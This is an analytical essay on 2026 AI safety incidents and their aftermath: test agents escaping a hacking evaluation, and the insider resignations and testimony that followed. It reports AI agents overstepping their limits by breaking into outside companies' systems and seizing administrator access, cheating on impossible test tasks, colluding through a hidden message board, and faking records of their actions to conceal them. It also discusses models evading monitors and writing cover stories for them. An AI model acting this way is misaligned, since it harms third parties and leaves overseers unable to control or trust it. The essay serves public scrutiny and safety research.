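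The argument may also justify continuing whatever Anthropic's position is. If Anthropic is behind, it can say that it has to catch up to have influence. If it is level, it can say that stopping would hand the lead to someone worse, and if it is ahead, it can say that its lead isn't large enough. The 2026 policy describes a situation in which Anthropic would have to delay, but lets the company decide whether that situation has arisen. A fixed standard would be more credible. For example, Anthropic could say in advance how many months ahead it would have to be before it paused to prepare its safeguards, and let METR or another outside group measure its lead.

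## How companies responded when their models broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had told them to do this. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. There is a dated record of how the companies responded to these incidents.

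### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its public products from hacking, to see what the models could do without them. It also meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with one another.

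Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages through a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

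Within hours, the agents had worked out a way to produce the flags. But they believed the grader would also check how they had got them, so they targeted Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

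Along the way, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents noticed that they had no permission. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and carried on, while others refused to take part.

The agents were trying to pass a test, with very little regard for whose computers they used, and their behavior doesn't look like an attempt to escape. More worrying, they also tried to hide what they had done. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of an agent's actions. All the fakes it found were small experiments, but they are an early version of the hidden failure that Kokotajlo expects a small safety team to miss.

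### How long OpenAI took to notice

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The dates below come from its August technical report.

| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 55 |
| A security alert goes off, and on-call staff let the test continue | 27 June | 23 |
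| Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared software service | 5 July | 15 |
| Agents get back onto the internet after OpenAI restarts its tests | 8 July | 12 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | 16 July | 4 |

A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, which may be why the staff on call on 27 June weren't more worried. But they had already worked out that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

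The response in early July is harder to excuse. Staff found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over the service. Staff took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response, who could have kept the tests off, did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had seen it in June.

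On 19 July, an alert about an attack on OpenAI itself finally led to an investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had contacted the FBI.

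OpenAI went public on 21 July, one day after making the connection. That was fast, but OpenAI probably couldn't have kept quiet for long, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence it had collected. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but left out the warnings in May, June and early July. It also described the main model as "pre-release", then explained a week later that this was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

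First announcements usually miss things, and OpenAI's August report was much more candid. OpenAI itself disclosed everything in the table that counts against it. The company also admitted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI's defence of its monitoring is less convincing. It has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it was using them on many training runs but not on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation OpenAI tuned its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitors may do worse on the next incident.

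### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at its offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The number of agent transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

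OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded:

- the incidents during training, which began in May;
- the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated and what it planned to fix.

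METR could therefore establish what the agents did in the middle of the incident, but it could not check how the company had behaved, so the account of the missed warnings depends on OpenAI's word. That account is unflattering, which is some reason to trust it, but an honest company can still misjudge which of its mistakes mattered.

The investigators also couldn't question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had cut off access to it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The three investigators couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but said it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. It also said Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

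OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public and limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its staff knew while editing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their findings. Investigators who need a company's goodwill to be invited back can't entirely avoid this pressure.

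METR thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. No law required OpenAI to allow it, and the company signed the agreement eight days after its first announcement, while its own investigation was still going on. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident itself a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

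Members of Congress wanted more than OpenAI had offered. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 10 August and received an answer on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to the company's reported restrictions on independent auditing.

### The pause and the next model

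OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access from the research environment involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's possible Critical rating gave OpenAI a separate reason to pause, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have paused because of the break-in alone. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)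 that OpenAI voluntarily told the Trump administration about Astra's delay.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay. By that measure, whether two weeks was long enough depends on what OpenAI had fixed by the end of the pause.

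The work was unfinished in late August. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Some research was slowly resuming, and the rest needed further upgrades. OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

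Both statements can be true, because a new model normally starts with pretraining and the hold was on reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI could also argue that a model early in training can't hack anyone, which leaves months to prepare. But it started building a stronger model before it had finished securing the environments for its existing ones. Those months will help only if OpenAI is willing to stop again if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

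OpenAI's permanent changes are better evidence of reform than the pause. The most important change is that when the monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the default was to carry on. OpenAI also now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The pause is over, but OpenAI will bear the cost of this monitoring for as long as it continues.

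Much of this monitoring depends on models reasoning in words that people can follow. Blumenthal (2026) complained in his letter to Altman that Astra was "even less auditable and more prone to deception" than earlier models. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people couldn't clearly interpret. He replied "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Researchers studying an OpenAI model a year earlier had already found reasoning that wasn't entirely in English and that they couldn't fully understand. OpenAI's new system also inspects models' internal activity, which may help when their written reasoning is unclear, but Hobbhahn said the field had no reliable solution yet.

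### Anthropic, Meta and Google check their own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing old ones. A week later it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it urged other developers to do similar reviews. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic checked, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*. By 9 September a search of 481 million transcripts had brought the total to four incidents.

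Anthropic disclosed the break-ins within a week of starting to look for them, but it was slow to start. It had missed the earliest incidents, from April, for about three months, and might have missed them for longer if OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI's embarrassing announcement led Anthropic to find break-ins it didn't know about, which is a practical argument for disclosure.

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic explained that the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts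 to find four models*. Anthropic admitted a "failure of operational security". To its credit, it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. A faulty set-up can't explain this case either, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in the institute's tests. Casar cited two unsanctioned actions that involved real accounts and services and that the task didn't require.

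METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, on much broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic had the advantage of going second, after people had seen what METR's six-day, narrowly scoped investigation at OpenAI left out.

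Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

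Anthropic described the impact of these actions as minimal, which is fair for a tip that went into a spam folder. In July it began searching its records for Claude's unauthorised actions on the internet, starting with cybersecurity tests, where it expected trouble. It didn't suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations until October, eleven weeks after the search began. That delay is hard to defend, but the suspension is a stronger measure than most of the earlier ones, because a model without internet access can't misuse it unless it breaks out first.

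Meta and Google also confirmed incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Four developers were affected within a few months, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Developers were testing models' hacking skills in environments that the models, or ordinary configuration mistakes, could open to the outside world.

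### Who should pay

A Senate homeland security subcommittee held the hearing on 30 September. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined his invitation. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings leave no public record, and Altman was the person best placed to explain why the tests had resumed on 7 July.

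Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their agents do. His planned bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that victims could already sue under state negligence and product-liability law, and that federal law against unfair or deceptive practices might apply as well. Criminal law is a worse fit because it usually requires proof of intent. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, at least when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.

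The outcome of a case like Hugging Face's would depend heavily on which rule applied. A prosecutor who had to prove intent would probably fail, since nobody at OpenAI meant to attack anyone. Under a recklessness rule, a court would ask what OpenAI knew, and the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July would be central. Under general strict liability, Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's agents caused the damage. The narrower version Ohm described, however, might not cover a company that merely hosts datasets.

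A recklessness rule could also make companies less candid. The best evidence against OpenAI is the report it chose to publish, and a company that expected a lawsuit might write a vaguer one. Strict liability reduces this problem because the victim doesn't need to prove what the company knew, but it makes developers pay damages even when they were careful.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaigning group, had filed the first lawsuit the day before the hearing, accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law. The group sought no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach had been serious.

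Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues worried more about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China wouldn't pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. AI executives had just signed another one at the White House on 29 September, accepting responsibility for developing their technology safely. President Trump called the document "morally binding".

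### Doubts about the models still inside

By November, the argument inside the companies had moved on to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models were far ahead of the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

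Her sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them, as the ExploitGym agents tried to do. The most advanced models also write down less of their reasoning, and some have written cover stories for whoever is monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

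Two dozen sources are a lot for one news story, but they are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. However, at least one named person agrees with the anonymous accounts. Anthropic's alignment lead had written openly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

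Some of the employees think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A third option is to keep the best models for internal use and sell only products built with them, for example in science or mathematics. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit first, and that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

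OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. It also rejected the idea that using a model only internally makes it safe.

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence that Anthropic is right about that. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and only a small number of its staff used it. Keeping a model in-house stops criminals from misusing it, but doesn't stop it from breaking out of a test. Kokotajlo's objections to secret development would also apply to a ban on releases. And because the company could still use the model in its own research, a ban would reduce its revenue without necessarily slowing its progress towards AGI.

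## The researchers who resigned in 2026 and what former staff testified

The employees who told Axios in November that they feared their companies' unreleased models spoke anonymously. By then several people had given up their jobs and said similar things under their own names. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and in October David Robinson explained why he had left OpenAI. Coxon, Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to the New York City Council, a few days after Kokotajlo spoke to the Senate.

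### Coxon's case against both companies

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics, spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, so he had no safety team or budget to defend. He had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and said neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC7 Los Angeles, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

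Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) reprints the full statement. Coxon begins by predicting superhuman systems that will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power. He says the people building them earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

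Coxon asks why they carry on if they believe this. He says many people at OpenAI have "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they have to get there first despite the risk. He calls this a "hubristic gamble" and thinks a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry. He believes that slowing down together is a better path for the companies, and that the Hugging Face attack has made an agreement between American companies easier to reach.

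Coxon's criticism of Anthropic is the more interesting one because it doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant or greedy. Every company can believe that it is the most responsible, though only one can be right, and each will then see a duty to race. His criticism is weakest on the alternative it proposes, because if the companies can't agree to slow down, or if China won't, following Anthropic's reasoning might still be the least bad option. Coxon partly concedes this, since he doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race. AFP also reports that he considers Anthropic's efforts genuine, and that he thinks no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown.

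The statement is weak evidence about timelines because "could kill us all by the end of the decade" gives no probability, and Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed.

### The colleagues who stayed and agreed

Public resignations with warnings had become fairly common by 2026, but people still at the company less often agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, although The Korea Times' summary of the AFP report attributes that estimate to Anthropic. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He also said that the company was trying its best and that the risk from current models was low.

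Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs ...".

Hubinger and Marks are better witnesses than Coxon on the state of alignment research, because alignment research is their job and they had no resignation to justify. They also posted while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which suggests that its staff can talk about risks fairly freely.

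Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied immediately to the Associated Press or AFP. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". According to Nolan, executives at both companies had also been arguing that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They accepted that a more powerful model's failures can be more severe. This greater severity can outweigh a lower failure rate. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as high.

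### Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left for reasons that had little to do with AGI. Early in 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and, as Fortune (2026) reports, ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others accepted terms like the Pentagon's.

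In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes trying to stop Google from doing the same. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal, and Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract terms. The terms ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, would review contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff.

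On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Turner later testified that they never finished. Google signed the contract later that month. Turner says Google accepted that it couldn't veto how the military used its models, and that the contract's ethical language isn't binding. Throughout March, senior managers had told him that Google wouldn't sign such a deal, though he had circulated a memo predicting that it would.

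Hassabis told staff that Google's AI principles hadn't changed and that the company had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. The first claim is hard to accept, since he had co-written the 2025 update that removed the principles' bans on weapons and surveillance. The second is more persuasive, because many people would prefer an elected government to decide how its army uses AI than leave the decision to a company's engineers. Turner replies that Google could have supplied the military and still refused particular uses. Sofia Liguori, another DeepMind engineer, said the company had responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust its leaders (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

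The contract is evidence of how a written commitment holds up under government pressure. On 24 February Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and two days later it said it would keep its limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threat to punish it. Evidently Anthropic will accept serious harm to itself to keep some commitments but not others.

Turner warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. But the outcome is public, and he had predicted it.

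### Robinson and trial and error

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

He criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He writes that OpenAI has thrived this way, but that the method "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He says his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. *OpenAI safety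 staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this as slow, careful planning with layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. But safeguards often share a weakness. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a closed test environment, security alerts and staff on call, and all three depended on somebody recognising that odd behaviour in a hacking test was a real emergency.

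The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate most of what can go wrong. Robinson writes, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," and this is true of isolating a test environment or stopping work when an alarm goes off. But nobody in any industry knows how to tell whether a capable model is deceiving its overseers. Some trial and error looks unavoidable for problems like that, and the argument is about whether it happens before or after release.

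OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)). It also pointed to tighter security in its research systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. Altman had said in September that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast the company moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)).

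In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI called off the launch of a new version of Astra, GPT-6.1, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin. This shows that OpenAI's safety tests could stop a launch, but it doesn't refute Robinson, whose complaint is about how much care goes into the work before a launch.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI has also merged safety with research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the change was made. Mark Chen told employees when announcing it that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That could well help, since a safety team that sees a model only a week before launch can't change much. But the people checking the model may end up reporting to the people who need it finished.

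### What Kokotajlo told the Senate and New York

Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September and to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council was considering a package of AI bills and had called its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. It subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, while Coxon came voluntarily, as Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

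In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo gave AI companies about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Today's researchers are like managers with AI employees, he said. After automation they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on explanations written by those AIs to know what was going on. He then explained why a company in that position would probably miss a serious fault:

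- Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow models' thinking by reading their written reasoning, but this is getting harder.
- Models are becoming superhuman hackers, and some have already doctored records of their own activity.

Rushing makes each of these problems worse. Kokotajlo described alignment as more like psychology than engineering, because developers train these systems without designing them in detail. He said that this, combined with the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things, means a company may believe it has solved a problem when it has "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

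Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are misaligned, and a test catches 90% of those without ever failing a sound model. It catches 18, so 82 models pass, of which 2 (about 2%) are misaligned. Now suppose misaligned models recognise the test three times out of four and behave well when they do. The test catches only 4 or 5 of the 20, and about 16% of the models that pass are misaligned. The developer then learns very little from a pass, since 20% of the models were misaligned to begin with.

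A quick fix can hide misalignment even if the model isn't deceptive. In the earlier example, the good test catches 18 of the 100 models. The developer retrains those 18 until they pass, but in half of them the retraining removes only the symptom the test detects. All 100 models now pass, but 11 are still misaligned. With more time, the developer could investigate why each of the 18 failed before trusting the fix.

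Kokotajlo's example was the Hugging Face attack. The agents had apparently been through alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests before they attacked. He told the council that OpenAI took days to find out, which understated the company's failure, because it had overlooked warning signs for weeks.

Other insiders support the claim about dependence on AI. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable, as admitting that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people don't check it very carefully.

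The prediction that tests will soon provide "almost no evidence" is less well supported. In this summer's incidents, the models misbehaved during tests, and the Claude models did so after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. So far, knowing about a test hasn't reliably made models behave. Developers can also look for misbehavior in ordinary use, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts. But these methods work on models that take little care to avoid being caught, and Kokotajlo worries that later models will take more.

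OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared before the council, and none of them could say how large the risk was. That may have been an honest answer, since nobody has a sound way to calculate it. Two of the former employees gave estimates. Coxon thinks it more likely than not that humanity loses control of AI on the current path, and Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

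### How much insider testimony proves

Each of these people saw some things at first hand and inferred others:

| Witness | Saw directly | Inferred or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining research and colleagues' private views at two companies | Humanity will probably lose control |
| Robinson | How OpenAI prepared 12 safety reports | Failures will grow with capability |
| Turner | How Google DeepMind handled his proposal | One-in-three chance of a takeover |
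| Kokotajlo | OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 | How the AI of 2028 may deceive its overseers |
| Hubinger and Marks | Alignment research at Anthropic | Hubinger's risk of more than 10% |

Someone who has worked inside a company is a much better witness to what is in the middle column than to what is in the last. Hubinger, Turner and Coxon have all seen frontier development up close, yet their estimates range from a tenth to more than half. The estimates aren't quite comparable, because losing control of AI need not mean that everyone dies, and only Hubinger gave a date. But their answers would probably be closer together if inside knowledge were enough to determine the risk. Machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey, most of whom had no such access, typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. When the question was specifically about losing control, they typically gave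 10%, which is about the same as Hubinger's estimate.

Employees who are content don't write resignation essays, so we can't infer from a handful of resignations whether 2% or 50% of the staff agree with them. In a company of 5,000 people, if only 2% think their employer is reckless, that is still 100 people, more than enough for a public resignation every month. An anonymous survey of current employees would be far more informative. But more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, so the concern goes well beyond the few who quit.

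Looking only at people who resigned or testified also misses worried people who stay quiet. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and quietly tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Others have shares they don't want to lose. At OpenAI, fear may also keep people quiet. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between Robinson's resignation and the dismissals, and a company may well have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but colleagues who were thinking of speaking up will have noticed them.

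Several witnesses saw only part of what happened. A pretraining researcher doesn't attend board meetings, and Turner never learned why the policy staff hadn't finished with his proposal. Kokotajlo left OpenAI more than two years ago, so his statements about its current models are informed analysis based on published reports and people like Selsam, rather than inside knowledge.

Robinson, unusually, started out sceptical of catastrophic risks. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall, who distrusts both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, asks whether this makes Robinson the reliable narrator he has been looking for. Robinson isn't a programmer and came from outside the Silicon Valley circles that have long worried about AI, but after three years at OpenAI he concluded that he couldn't rule out their fears. Marshall is impressed but wonders whether anyone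 can work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. He adds that it may not matter for policy whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the companies are just sloppy, because the same strict regulation would suit both cases.

Financial interests can encourage either silence or alarm. Anyone holding Anthropic shares in September had good reason to keep quiet, because the company was reportedly hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Hubinger and Marks spoke anyway, and testimony against one's own interest usually deserves extra weight. People who have left can benefit from raising alarm. Kokotajlo runs a research group whose importance depends on AGI being near, and a frightening resignation letter brings more invitations than a mild one. But these rewards are small compared with what a senior researcher can earn by staying.

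Coxon insists that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". A cynic could reply that such warnings required no sacrifice from anyone, because saying that a product might end the world also advertises its power. Coxon's claim that these systems will soon revolutionise every field would indeed help to sell shares. But no marketing department would add that the company has no plan for controlling its product, that its staff are gambling with everyone's lives, or that governments may need to ban improvements to it. Still, the warnings didn't keep investors away. Ten weeks after Coxon's posts, Anthropic held the largest share sale in history. Investors may not have believed him, or they may have noticed only his claim that the technology would revolutionise every field.

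Past warnings have a mixed record. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse, then reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the model. Warnings about how companies behave have been more accurate. Turner's memo about the Pentagon deal was right, contrary to his managers' assurances. Jan Leike's complaint in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat at OpenAI fits what the company later admitted about the alarms it missed this summer. That fit deserves limited weight, though, because Anthropic, where Leike went next, took about three months to notice its own models' first break-ins.

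Warnings of extinction can't build up this kind of record. If Hubinger's estimate is only slightly above 10%, he thinks humanity has a nearly 90% chance of surviving the decade, so survival to 2036 wouldn't show that he was wrong. People have to judge such estimates by the reasoning behind them. People can check the more modest claims in the middle column, which already bear on whether these companies are ready for AGI.

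### Leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at those companies. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a safety researcher who fixes a model's worst behaviour may be helping the company release it sooner.

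He also writes that for years he played down the dangers of his field because he loved the work, which he now calls motivated reasoning. His readers may be doing the same when they conclude that the job they enjoy is also the one where they can do the most good.

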